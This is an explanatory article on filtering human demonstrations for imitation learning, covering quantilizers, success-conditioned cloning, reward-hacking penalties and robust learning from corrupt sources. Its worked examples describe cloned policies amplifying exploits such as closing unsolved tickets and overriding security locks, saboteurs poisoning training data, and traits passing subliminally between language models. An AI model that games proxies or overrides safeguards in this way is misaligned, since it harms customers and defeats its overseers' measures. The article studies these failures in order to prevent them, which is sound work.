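# Filtering human demonstrations by person, by episode or by step

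## What are the three ways of filtering recordings of human work?

Imitation learning trains an AI system on recordings of people at work until its behaviour resembles theirs. The method suits work that nobody can fully write down as rules, such as driving a car or calming an angry customer. But people make mistakes, have bad days and sometimes cheat, and a system that copies them will copy that too. Developers therefore filter the recordings before training. They can remove all of a person's recordings, whole attempts at a task, or single actions. The choice affects how well the system works, how far its behaviour departs from ordinary human behaviour, and whether it picks up the habits of people who gamed the measure of success.

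Recordings of human work can be very detailed. In 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. The company wanted AI agents that could handle office tasks on their own. By mid-September it had suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal leak of the collected data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

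Customer support is an older example and easier to follow, because companies already store every conversation and record how it ended.

### From a support ticket to a policy

Suppose a customer writes that she cannot log in. A support agent asks whether caps lock is on, then whether she has changed her password recently, then sends a reset link, and closes the ticket once she says the link works. The agent is a *demonstrator*, a person whose recorded work serves as training data. The whole record of the ticket, from opening to closing, is an *episode*, which research papers also call a "trajectory" or "demonstration". A *step* is one action and the situation in which the agent took it, in this case a reply and the conversation up to that point.

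A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each situation s. *Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did. Training increases the sum of log π(a|s) over all the recorded steps, which is highest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that when a customer has been silent for ten minutes, agents send a reminder 70 times in 100 and close the ticket the other 30. A well-fitted policy will close the ticket about 30% of the time, even if closing it is the worse choice, because training doesn't take into account which action is better. Filtering changes the frequencies. Removing half of the closures leaves 15 against 70 reminders, so the policy closes the ticket about 18% of the time.

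The company in this example wants its customers' problems solved, but its database records whether tickets were closed. "Ticket closed" is a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what the company wants. An agent who closes a ticket while the customer is still locked out has found an *exploit*, behaviour that scores well on the proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure.

City service records show how imprecise this proxy can be. Many American cities run a 311 line for requests such as fixing potholes and broken street lights. According to an audit document from Kansas City, Missouri, each department's management decides what "closed" means, and the definitions range from creating a work order to confirming the repair by inspection. In Chicago, departments often close duplicate complaints without explanation and without marking them as duplicates, according to the Chicago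 Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026). Closing duplicates is proper, but the label "closed" is a problem for anyone training on these records because it can mean a filled pothole, a duplicate or, in Kansas City, a job that nobody has started.

Speed is no safer as a measure. ICMI's *Expert's Angle*, a column from a call-centre trade body, lists average handle time (the minutes an agent takes per contact) among the metrics that can hurt service. Agents with a time target may rush the call without solving the problem, or transfer the customer too readily.

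### What to drop, and on what evidence

With these records in hand, a developer who wants a better support system has three obvious moves.

One way is to filter by person. The developer checks each agent's record, excludes those with poor results, and trains on everything the others did. This takes little work because it requires only one decision per agent, but it discards the excluded agents' good tickets along with their bad ones and keeps the remaining agents' mistakes.

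Another way is to filter by episode. The developer discards every ticket that did not end in "closed", whoever handled it. A rule that keeps or drops an episode based on its final result is an *outcome filter*. It ignores how the agent reached that result, so if a ticket was closed after six useless replies and one good one, all seven go into the training data.

The third way is to drop steps. A reviewer reads the conversation and rejects individual replies, such as one in which the agent blamed the customer. Deleting a rejected reply would leave the customer responding to something that is no longer there. Developers can instead use *masking*, where they keep the reply as context for what follows but do not train the system to reproduce it.

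A filter's *unit of selection* is what it keeps or rejects as a whole, and its *acceptance rate* is the share it keeps. The filter can tell good from bad using evidence about results or evidence about conduct, regardless of its unit of selection or acceptance rate.

| Unit | Judged by results | Judged by conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Keep agents who close a large share of their tickets | Keep agents whose sampled conversations pass an audit |
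| Episode | Keep tickets that ended in "closed" | Keep tickets whose full transcript a reviewer finds sound |
| Step | Keep replies after which the customer reports progress | Keep replies that a reviewer approves on their merits |

In practice, developers tend to judge people by their record, episodes by their outcome and steps by *process review*, which means judging each step on its merits whatever the final result. Because these pairings are so common, an effect of the evidence can easily be mistaken for an effect of the unit being filtered (person, episode or step). Suppose one support agent closes 95% of her tickets, but a fifth of those closures leave the problem unsolved, so she solves 76%. Another closes only 80% but solves every one of them. A filter on people ranks the first agent higher if it uses closures, and the second higher if it uses an auditor's calls to a sample of customers.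 Filtering by step doesn't protect against exploits either if each step is judged by a quick result. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) note in *Generative AI at Work* that the best support agents often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but saves time later. A filter that scored each reply by how quickly the conversation then moved on would remove these useful questions.

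Evidence about conduct can be flawed too. The ICMI column's list of harmful metrics includes both handle time and call monitoring scores, which supervisors give when they grade an agent's calls. A checklist for good conduct is also a proxy, and agents can learn to satisfy it.

The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied combined all three units. It suggested replies to the support agents of a large software firm, and it learned from past conversations. These carried two labels for the episode, whether the agent resolved the problem and how long the conversation took, and one for the person, whether the firm considered the agent a "top" performer. The developer used the labels to find patterns that predicted resolution and short handling times. Further training applied to steps, favouring single replies that showed empathy or supplied the right technical documentation and discouraging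 unprofessional language. This approach is softer than filtering, since labelled conversations from weaker agents could stay in the data as contrast.

The agents also had an incentive to exploit the firm's metrics, because it judged them by handle time, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, and paid bonuses based on their performance relative to one another. In the journal version of the study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), access to the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average, while the most skilled agents saw small declines in quality. Because this result compares agents with and without the tool, it can't show which of the labels produced the gain, or whether the assistant would have done as well without any of them.

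### Why stay close to what people do?

Developers have a reason to limit how hard they filter, because the score doesn't measure everything that matters. If a high score were the only aim, a developer could filter as hard as the supply of data allowed, or give up on imitation and let the system search for whatever action scores best. But a system that maximises closed tickets may settle on a reply that no support agent would send, and nobody will know from experience how that reply affects customers. Human behaviour has a track record, and people in a given job mostly avoid disasters, including ones that nobody thought to write into the score.

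Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a formal proposal in 2016. Her *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, which can be the distribution of actions people take in the situation. It ranks those actions by the proxy and samples at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the highest-scoring tenth of what people do, keeping the relative frequencies of the actions within that tenth. When q = 1, it simply imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a system that always takes the highest-scoring action any person would ever take.

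*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes how a quantilizer can work by ordering demonstrations by their proxy score and imitating only those in the top fraction q. A developer who keeps the best-scoring tenth of the tickets and runs behavioural cloning on them has therefore built an approximate 0.1-quantilizer. It is approximate because the developer has only a sample of human behaviour and the trained policy never fits that sample exactly.

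The safety argument rests on one inequality. Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off get probability zero. The actions above it together made up a fraction q of the base distribution and must now add up to 1, so each has its old probability divided by q. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is no more than this.) Hence, for every action,

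Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people. A maximiser has no such limit. If people take an action one time in a million and it happens to score best, the maximiser takes it every time.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning harm that the proxy does not register, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

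Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of ordinary human behaviour, so the quantilizer's is at most 1/q times as high. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises Taylor's results, gives limits of 10 times the human cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. No other strategy with the same cap on hidden cost is sure to score higher on the proxy than quantilizing.

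Suppose one reply in 10,000 sends a customer's private records to a stranger, and each leak costs $50,000. The expected cost is $5 per reply. A 0.1-quantilizer leaks records in at most one reply in 1,000, so its expected cost is at most $50 per reply. The cost reaches $50 only if every leaking reply ranks in the top tenth by the proxy. If leaks are unrelated to the proxy score, their rate stays the same.

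The guarantee assumes that costs are never negative, and it can fail without that condition. Suppose half of all replies pass a doubtful case to a specialist, each saving $10 of later trouble that the score ignores, and the other half close the ticket at a hidden cost of $10. The average hidden cost among people is zero, so the guarantee would limit the quantilizer's expected hidden cost to 1/q times zero, which is also zero. But a 0.5-quantilizer that ranks replies by closures takes only the second kind and incurs $10 every time. Carey extends the guarantee to such cases, provided the hidden benefit of an action never exceeds some amount b. The expected hidden cost is then at most k/q + b(1−q)/q, where k is the most that people's own behaviour costs on average. With k = 0, b = $10 and q = 0.5, this limit is $10, the same as the cost in the example. If hidden benefits have no upper limit,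 only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

The bound's usefulness depends on humans rarely causing the harm themselves. Carey states this as an assumption about teaching, that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the score but must then respect it in the demonstrations. The assumption seems to hold for leaked records at most support desks, but it may not hold for closing tickets unsolved. If agents do that on 5% of tickets, a 0.1-quantilizer may do it on half of them and still satisfy the inequality. The bound therefore gives much weaker protection against a common exploit that the proxy rewards than against a rare disaster.

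According to MIRI's summary, the result depends strongly on how one specifies the base distribution, and ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The second point is relevant to anything that acts many times in a row, such as a support agent, so it matters whether the "action" in the inequality is a reply, a ticket or a person's whole way of working.

A filter changes the base distribution, and the reassuring track record belongs to everything people do, including their mistakes. Suppose a developer keeps only a fifth of the recorded tickets and uses them as the base for a 0.1-quantilizer. The filter can make an action 5 times as likely and the quantilizer can make it 10 times as likely again, so it can end up 50 times as likely as it was among people. In the example of the leaked records, the guaranteed ceiling rises from one reply in 1,000 to one in 200. A filter can also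 make the base distribution safer. If a reviewer recognises leaks and removes those tickets, the quantilizer starts from a lower rate of harm.

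## How far can each filter move the data away from what people did?

Filtered data can stay close to human behaviour in three ways, and a filter can preserve one while breaking another. The data are *authentic* if every kept record happened. They are *proportionate* if they contain whole episodes in the same proportions as people produce them. They are *attainable* if some real person or group would produce the same mix by doing the work again with every attempt recorded.

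If a filter keeps a thousand flawless tickets out of a million, each ticket is real, but the set doesn't reflect how often tickets go that well. A team probably couldn't achieve an all-flawless record either, because some customers stop replying whatever the agent does.

| What the developer removes | Authentic? | Proportionate? | Attainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | Only for the people who remain | Yes |
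| Episodes | Yes | No | Not always |
| Steps | Not if deletion leaves gaps | No | Not always |

Filtering by person moves the data least, because the people who remain did all of the remaining work. Filtering by episode can leave a mix of episodes that nobody could produce. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives the example of a gambler. If a filter keeps only the winning rounds, the gambler always wins in the data, which no way of playing the real game could achieve. Deleting steps leaves a conversation that never took place. Masking steps keeps the conversation intact, but a policy trained on the other steps may still combine them into episodes that no person has ever produced.

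### The limit for episodes and people

How far the proportions can shift is a matter of arithmetic. Let P(τ) be the share of human episodes that are of kind τ, and let f(τ) be the fraction of that kind that passes the filter. The overall acceptance rate is b = Σ P(τ)f(τ), and among the kept episodes kind τ has the share

P(τ)f(τ)/b ≤ P(τ)/b,

since f(τ) can't exceed 1. This is the quantilizer's inequality with b in place of q, but it doesn't need a ranking. It holds for any rule, even a foolish one.

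When an exploit always passes the filter, its share of the data rises by the maximum possible factor, which is one divided by the fraction of data kept. Suppose agents close 80% of all tickets, and 2% of all tickets are ones they closed without solving anything. Keeping only closed tickets raises their share to 2%/0.8 = 2.5%. A mild filter like this does little damage, but one that kept only the fastest tenth of tickets could raise the share to 20%.

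The same limit holds when the developer excludes people. Here f(τ) is the share of τ-episodes that came from the people who stay, and b is the share of episodes kept, which may differ a lot from the share of people kept. If a desk excludes half its agents and those agents handled 80% of the tickets, then b is 0.2 and the limit is 5, not 2. A behaviour reaches this limit only if none of the excluded people ever showed it.

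If the desk sends different tickets to different agents, the calculation has to be done separately for each type of request, because the trained system will serve all the customers. For example, if the remaining agents handled 20% of all tickets but only 2% of the refund disputes, the system's behaviour in refund disputes can differ from the old desk's by a factor of 50.

### Removing steps multiplies the shift

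For single actions the calculation starts in the same way. In situation s, people take action a with probability π(a|s), and a reviewer accepts a fraction r(s,a) of those actions. The acceptance rate in that situation is α(s) = Σ π(a|s)r(s,a). A policy cloned from the accepted steps takes action a with probability

π(a|s)r(s,a)/α(s) ≤ π(a|s)/α(s).

But an episode consists of many steps, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the customer's responses. The filter leaves the responses alone and can raise the probability of every action. Over T steps an episode can therefore become up to

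1/(α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

times as likely as it was among people, where α₁ to α_T are the acceptance rates in the situations along the way.

Suppose people doing a 100-step task pause to check their work on 10% of the steps, with each step independent of the others. A reviewer who considers pauses a waste of time rejects them all, so the acceptance rate is 90% at every step. The probability that a person completes an episode without pausing is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 37,600, but a policy cloned from the accepted steps never pauses. Even with 10,000 recordings, the developer would most likely have no example of a person doing the whole task that way.

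Removing a tenth of the steps has the same effect on the policy as discarding every episode that contains a rejected step. A 100-step episode has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of passing without a rejection, so discarding episodes this way keeps only one in 37,600. Keeping only those episodes divides their probabilities by 0.9¹⁰⁰, and cloning the accepted steps divides them by 0.9 at each of the 100 steps, so the result is the same.

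The match is exact only if the acceptance rate is the same in every situation and all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, keeping only episodes with no rejected steps favours short ones, which have fewer chances to fail. If acceptance rates vary, this filter can also favour some actions over others. Suppose half the agents open with a guess and half with a question, and the reviewer rejects half of the replies that follow a guess but none that follow a question. Keeping only tickets with no rejected replies leaves one guess for every two questions. Removing only the rejected replies leaves guesses and questions equally common, because the reviewer never rejected the guess itself.

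### How cloning can break the limit for episodes

The 1/b limit applies to the kept data, but a developer cares about the trained policy. The policy's behavior can differ from the kept data when chance affects what happens after an action.

Suppose agents handle a set of very hard tickets. On 10% of them, the agent rolls the customer's account back to an earlier version. This risky move fixes the problem outright one time in ten and otherwise locks the account. The agent can then close the ticket only by overriding the security lock, which agents do 1% of the time and which always works. On the other 90% of tickets, the agent takes the safe option of asking questions, which leads to a closed ticket 5% of the time.

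People close 5.59% of these tickets, so a filter that keeps only the closed ones can raise an episode's share of the data by a factor of at most 1/0.0559, or 17.9. The columns below give the share of each kind of episode in the unfiltered human data, in the kept data, and in the output of a policy that fits the kept data perfectly.

| Episode | People | Kept data | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
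| Questions, closed | 4.5% | 80.5% | 4.0% |
| Questions, not closed | 85.5% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Rollback, closed outright | 1.0% | 17.9% | 1.9% |
| Rollback, lock, override | 0.09% | 1.6% | 17.5% |
| Rollback, lock, no override | 8.91% | 0% | 0% |

The override is 17.9 times as common in the kept data as in the original demonstrations, which is within the limit, but it is 195 times as common when the cloned policy is deployed. In the kept data, accounts locked after only 8% of rollbacks. The policy learns from these data to roll accounts back about twice as often as people did and to override every lock. In deployment, accounts lock after 90% of its rollbacks, the same rate as for people before filtering.

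*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) distinguishes the situations found in successful recordings from those that a policy cloned from them will meet. The policy imitates the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". Russo's notation can also be used to calculate the size of the gap. Let V(s) be the probability that a person in situation s succeeds, and Q(s,a) the same probability once the person has taken action a. By Bayes' rule, a policy cloned from the successes takes each action Q(s,a)/V(s) times as often as people do. For the override episode, this factor is 0.109/0.0559 for the rollback and 1/0.01 for the override, which gives a product of 195.

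If chance played no part, each action would lead to one fixed next situation, and Q(s,a) would equal V of that situation. Every numerator would cancel the following denominator, leaving only 1/V at the start, or 1/b. The cancellation fails in the example because the lock is bad luck, which cuts the chance of success from 10.9% to 1%. That is a factor of 10.9, and 17.9 times 10.9 is 195.

The type of task therefore matters. When a language model writes a single answer, chance plays no part in what follows each word it chooses, because the word is simply added to the text so far. Russo shows that the kept data and the cloned policy then visit the same situations, so the limit still holds. It may not hold in a conversation, where nobody knows what the customer will write next.

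Russo presents cloning successes as a *conservative* method, and it is conservative when movement is measured by the χ² divergence, as Russo does. This measure takes the ratio of new to old probability for each action, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages the squares, weighted by how often people took each action. If the definition of success matches what the developer wants, exact cloning never lowers the success rate, and in each situation the policy moves away from what people did only as far as the choice of action affects success. In the example, people closed 5.6% of tickets and the policy closes 23.5%. The policy's divergence is 0.10 at the opening and 99 once an account has locked.

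The average is much lower than that 99, at about 1.7, because Russo weights each situation by how often it appears in the successful recordings, and only 1.6% of those recordings contain a lock. But the policy will meet a locked account on 17.5% of its tickets. This is not a problem if closing the ticket is all that matters. If overriding the lock is an exploit, the exploit has gone from 1.6% of closures to about three-quarters.

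Paster and colleagues state that a policy cloned from selected episodes will reliably produce the outcome they were selected for if and only if the selection leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged. That is, after any given series of actions, the next situation must be as likely in the kept episodes as in all of them. In a simple gambling example that breaks this condition, the recordings contain three actions in equal numbers. The first always pays 1, the second pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average overall, and the third never pays exactly 1. If the filter keeps only the episodes that paid 1, a third of them used the second action. The policy cloned from them averages −0.17, and more data would not raise that average.

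This doesn't contradict Russo, because the chance of being paid 1 rose from 50% to 83%. The filter didn't account for the size of the losses. Paster and colleagues address this by grouping episodes by the behaviour they show and labelling each episode with its group's average result instead of its own. In their gambling test, the policy then earned the maximum of 1.0, while a policy that relied on the results of individual episodes earned −0.02.

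Excluding people mostly avoids this problem. Selecting agents doesn't control how customers reply, so the remaining records show accounts locking as often as they really do, and the limit carries over to the cloned policy. However, an agent with only a few tickets may have a good record by luck. The policy also needs to see the history of the episode, as Russo notes for recordings that come from a mixture of policies. Suppose half the agents always reset the password and then send an email, while the others always ask a security question and then telephone. A policy that can't see its own first move will follow a reset with a phone call on a quarter of its tickets, which no agent ever did.

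### Quantilizing each action or the whole policy

If a developer applied the quantilizer's limit to each reply separately, a 0.1-quantilizer could make some conversations of 100 replies up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely, which is too weak a limit to exclude anything.

For tasks with many steps, Carey deals with this by treating a whole policy as a single action and scoring it by its total over an episode, so the factor 1/q applies only once. Excluding people is the filter closest to this idea, because each person's way of working is a policy, and their average over many episodes is a fair estimate of its score. Carey's experiments instead rank single episodes, whose scores depend on luck as well as on the quality of the policy.

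Quantilizing whole policies limits what a system can achieve. If people solve a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer over whole policies solves it at most once in 100. Quantilizing each action can achieve much more, since it can combine good moves that no person has combined. But a system that achieves what people almost never achieve can't also be held to what they commonly do. A hundred actions that are each in the top 1% don't add up to a policy in the top 1%, and the resulting policy may lie far outside anything people do. Any safety it has must come from something other than the 1/q limit.

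*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) filters single actions in recorded data. It estimates the value Q of each action, removes those below a chosen quantile of the values of people's actions in the same situation, and imitates the rest. The paper offers a proof that this is a safe way to improve a policy, where improvement means a higher expected return. The proof does not cover harm that the return leaves out.

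Whether quantilizing each action is dangerous depends on how harm accumulates. In the example of the worker who never pauses, people left 90% of steps unchecked and the system leaves 100% unchecked. If every unchecked step carries its own small risk, the expected harm rises by only 11%. If the harm comes only after 100 unchecked steps in a row, it becomes 37,600 times as likely. Taylor's original work covers a favourable case, a series of independent decisions whose scores and hidden costs add up, so a limit on each decision also limits the total.

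The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to decisions that affect one another. Her version limits how often a policy *visits* each situation, instead of how likely it is to take each action. Write Z(s) for the share of time that the new policy spends in situation s, counting later steps for less, and Z₀(s) for the share of time that people spend there. The policy maximises

expected score − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)),

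where η sets how much weight to give to hidden costs. The largest ratio appears because the hidden cost might lie entirely in the situation whose frequency has grown the most.

Kosoy assumes a finite number of situations and actions, known probabilities for what follows each action, and a hidden harm that is never negative, depends only on the current situation and adds up over time. Harm can easily depend on more than the current situation. If it depends on how many steps in a row have gone unchecked, the description of a situation has to include that count, or the formula will not account for it. Under these assumptions a computer can find the best policy efficiently, and the policy needs to know only the current situation and the time. But a developer can't produce this policy just by sorting recordings and sampling from the top fraction, because some patterns of visits to situations can't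 be produced by any policy.

Experiments with simulators support the focus on situations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used flawed scores to train policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. They penalised each policy for departing from a base policy, either in its action probabilities or in its *occupancy measure*, which is how often it reaches each situation and what it does there. One simulator modelled the blood glucose of patients with type 1 diabetes, and its score put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in each action, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

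The base policy scored −72.6 thousand points on the true goal, and a policy with no penalty scored −599 thousand. The penalty on actions did no better than the base policy, at −73.4 thousand. The penalty on occupancy raised the score to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true goal. In a traffic simulator, the penalty on actions was nearly as good as the one on occupancy. These are medians of five runs at whichever penalty strength worked best, and a developer who can't measure the true goal would not know which strength that is. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that nearly all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee a gain on the true goal. The two kinds of penalty are the same when the whole task is a single response.

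Their guarantee for occupancy shows how hard a developer can afford to filter. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true goal in the base policy's behaviour, and measure both gains in standard deviations of that behaviour. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where χ² is the divergence between the new and the old occupancy. Suppose the task is a single choice, the proxy scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.8. Keeping the best share b outright gives a χ² of 1/b − 1. For the top half this is 1, the proxy gain is about 0.80 and the term to subtract is 0.60, so the true goal must improve by at least 0.25 standard deviations. For the top tenth χ² is 9. The proxy gain rises to 1.75, but the term to subtract rises to 1.80 and the guarantee is gone. The true goal may well still improve, but the formula no longer promises it.

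A limit on χ² is also looser than the 1/b limit for rare disasters. Russo shows that the highest probability a χ² limit allows for a rare action grows with the square root of the action's original probability. With a χ² of 9, something people do once in 10,000 times could rise to about 3%. If the developer reaches the same χ² by keeping the top tenth, the 1/b limit holds the action to 0.1%.

Penalties on occupancy may also penalize real improvements, which can lead to unfamiliar situations too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four gridworlds, small simulated tasks on a grid. It compared a safe starting policy, a policy that learned to exploit the flawed score it was trained on, and a policy trained on the true goal. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked the policy trained on the true goal above both of the others.

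Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the honest policy scores 2 points more than the safe one and diverges by 4 units more, while the exploiting policy scores 10 points more than the safe one and diverges by 8 units more. The honest policy beats the safe one only if the penalty is below 0.5 points per unit of divergence, and it beats the exploiting one only if the penalty is above 2, so no penalty makes it the best of the three.

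## What happens when whole people are excluded?

Excluding people shifts the data less than filtering by episode or step, but it relies heavily on one judgement per person, usually based on their track record. An agent with a poor record may be bad at the job, or may have had difficult customers and bad luck. Good records can also mislead, because some people get them by cheating.

### Telling skill from luck

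Think of the score on each ticket as the agent's skill, which stays the same from ticket to ticket, plus luck, which doesn't. The *reliability* of a record is the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. Averaging over n tickets leaves the variance of skill alone and divides the variance of luck by n, so the reliability of the average is

ρₙ = nρ₁/(1 + (n − 1)ρ₁),

where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single ticket. Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula and use it to predict how much a longer test will help.

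Suppose ρ₁ is 0.1, so the variance of luck on a single ticket is nine times the variance of skill. If the variance of skill is 1, averaging over 10 tickets reduces the variance of luck from 9 to 0.9, and the reliability is 1/1.9, or 0.53. With 50 tickets, the reliability is 0.85. Suppose also that skill and luck both follow bell curves, and the developer keeps the half of the agents with the better records. With 10 tickets per agent, 24% of the agents kept are in the lower half by skill, and with 50 tickets per agent, 13% still are.

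Real records can be this noisy. *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care* analysed patients' ratings of how well 105 family doctors communicated. Differences between doctors explained 6.4% of the variance, and differences between practices explained another 1.8%. Nearly all the rest came from differences between patients rating the same doctor. If the combined 8.2% is the reliability of one rating, the formula gives a reliability of 0.7 after about 26 ratings and 0.8 after about 45, close to the study's own thresholds of 27 and 46.

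The reliability required depends on the use. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* treated anything above 0.7 as high and 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable, and left out physicians with fewer than 10 patients. A minimum number of cases is easy to apply, but it removes newcomers and part-timers, however good they are. The alternative is to pull each person's record towards the group's average, moving less reliable records further. If a desk closes 80% of its tickets and a new agent has closed all of her first ten, the best estimate of her long-run rate is 80% plus 0.53 times the 20-point difference, or about 90.5%.

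Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that the formula describes how fast reliability approaches 1 when a test's questions are random draws from a large pool and the errors are uncorrelated. These conditions are weaker than the interchangeable questions that textbooks often require, but under them the formula can overestimate the reliability of short tests that mix several abilities. The condition that errors are uncorrelated can fail at a support desk. If an outage spoils a week of tickets for the night shift, more tickets from the same week won't average out its effect.

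In *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) collected recordings from 15 lay users who steered robots with a phone, and noted that such users' expertise changes over time. An average over all of a person's sessions would then misrepresent both their early and their later skill. Dropping someone's first few sessions may be better than dropping the person.

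### When some people get the harder work

More data reduces the effect of luck on a person's record, but it doesn't correct for an unfair allocation of tasks. Suppose Ana is better than Ben at both password problems (she solves 96%, he solves 90%) and refund disputes (52% and 40%). Because Ana is good with disputes, her manager gives her nine of them for every password problem, and Ben gets the reverse. Ana then solves 56% of her tickets and Ben solves 85%. A filter on raw records would wrongly exclude Ana, and a longer record would make the developer more confident in that decision.

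The remedy is to compare each agent's solve rate with the rate an average colleague would have achieved on the same mix of tickets. If the desk solves 93% of password problems and 46% of disputes, Ana's expected rate is 50.7%, and she beats it by 5.7 points. Ben falls 3.3 points short of his expected rate.

This adjustment only covers recorded differences in difficulty. If Ana also gets the angriest customers and the database has no field for anger, her adjusted record will still look too low. Random allocation would solve the problem, and a desk could allocate just some of its tickets at random, say a tenth, and judge agents on those.

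### A corrupt minority

The argument for filtering by person is strongest when some people do harm on purpose. Suppose 5% of agents want to teach the future system to skip the identity check before it resets a password. Honest agents skip the check 20% of the time because they are in a hurry. If the records carry no names, the saboteurs can skip it every time, which raises the overall skip rate from 20% to 24%. Nobody could distinguish these records from those of a desk of honest agents who skip the check 24% of the time.

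Once the records include names, people who always skip the check are easy to find. To stay hidden, saboteurs have to keep their rates within the range that chance produces among honest agents, which narrows as the records grow. Over k resets, the standard deviation of an honest agent's rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/k), which is 4 percentage points for 100 resets and 0.4 for 10,000. Saboteurs who stay within two standard deviations can raise the overall rate by 0.4 points over 100 resets and by 0.04 over 10,000.

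Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, turned this idea into a theorem. The aim is to learn a distribution p over n possible outcomes. Each source supplies a batch of at least k independent samples. At least a share 1 − ε of the sources are honest, which means that each draws its samples from a distribution within η of p, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The other sources can supply anything, and may even choose it after seeing all the honest data. If ε is below 1/900 and the number of sources is at least of the order of (n + k)/ε², their method recovers p with an error of at most a constant times

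η + ε/√k.

They also prove that no method can reliably get the error below 2η + ε/√(2k), even with infinitely many sources. When samples aren't grouped by source, the unavoidable error is of order ε, so knowing who supplied each sample reduces it by a factor of about √k.

The original method's running time grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a much faster method that deletes whole sources, so it is a filter on people in the sense used here. For a given set of outcomes, it compares each source's frequency with the median frequency across sources. Sources within a tolerance of the median score zero, and the others score the square of their distance from it. The method then deletes sources at random, with chances proportional to their scores, until the total score is low enough. Under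 the paper's conditions, each deleted source has at least a 95% chance of being corrupt. The analysis allows up to 40% of sources to be corrupt.

The constants in the proof are large, though. With a tenth of sources corrupt, the tolerance is 68 percentage points for batches of 100 samples and 6.8 points for batches of 10,000. Without batches, corrupt data could cause an error of one-tenth, and the guaranteed error falls below that only when each source supplies more than 20,000 samples. The method did far better in simulations, where Jain and Orlitsky got estimates nearly as good as if they had known which sources to ignore, even with up to 49% of sources corrupt.

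The more serious limit is η, the disagreement among honest people, because longer records don't reduce it. If honest agents' true rates of skipping the check range from 10% to 30%, a saboteur can skip it 30% of the time indefinitely without standing out. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for models trained jointly by many computers, some of which are hostile. It can give no meaningful guarantee unless something limits how much the honest computers' data differ. The problem is harder still for a policy, which needs a distribution for every situation, because an agent with thousands of recorded steps may have faced a given situation only twice.

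If half the sources are corrupt, no method can tell from their data alone which half is honest, because either could be. Qiao and Valiant mention one way around this, adding a small amount of verified data.

### Traits that no single output shows

An author's influence can survive even when all their outputs look harmless, though the evidence for this comes from AI authors. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy often developed a preference for owls.

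A reviewer checking each answer separately would have found nothing to object to. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40–92% of the effect in three small models and 5–36% in four larger ones. Part of the signal can therefore lie in frequencies across a whole body of work, which a reviewer can see only by looking at one author's outputs together.

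The effect also occurs in ordinary prose, but less reliably. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's paraphrases of unrelated sentences, after strict checks on the paraphrases' content. Two of the five traits transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The study could not fully rule out slight differences in meaning between those paraphrases and neutral ones.

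Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) called subliminal learning fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small add-on. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) matched the one from training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt, against 9% before training.

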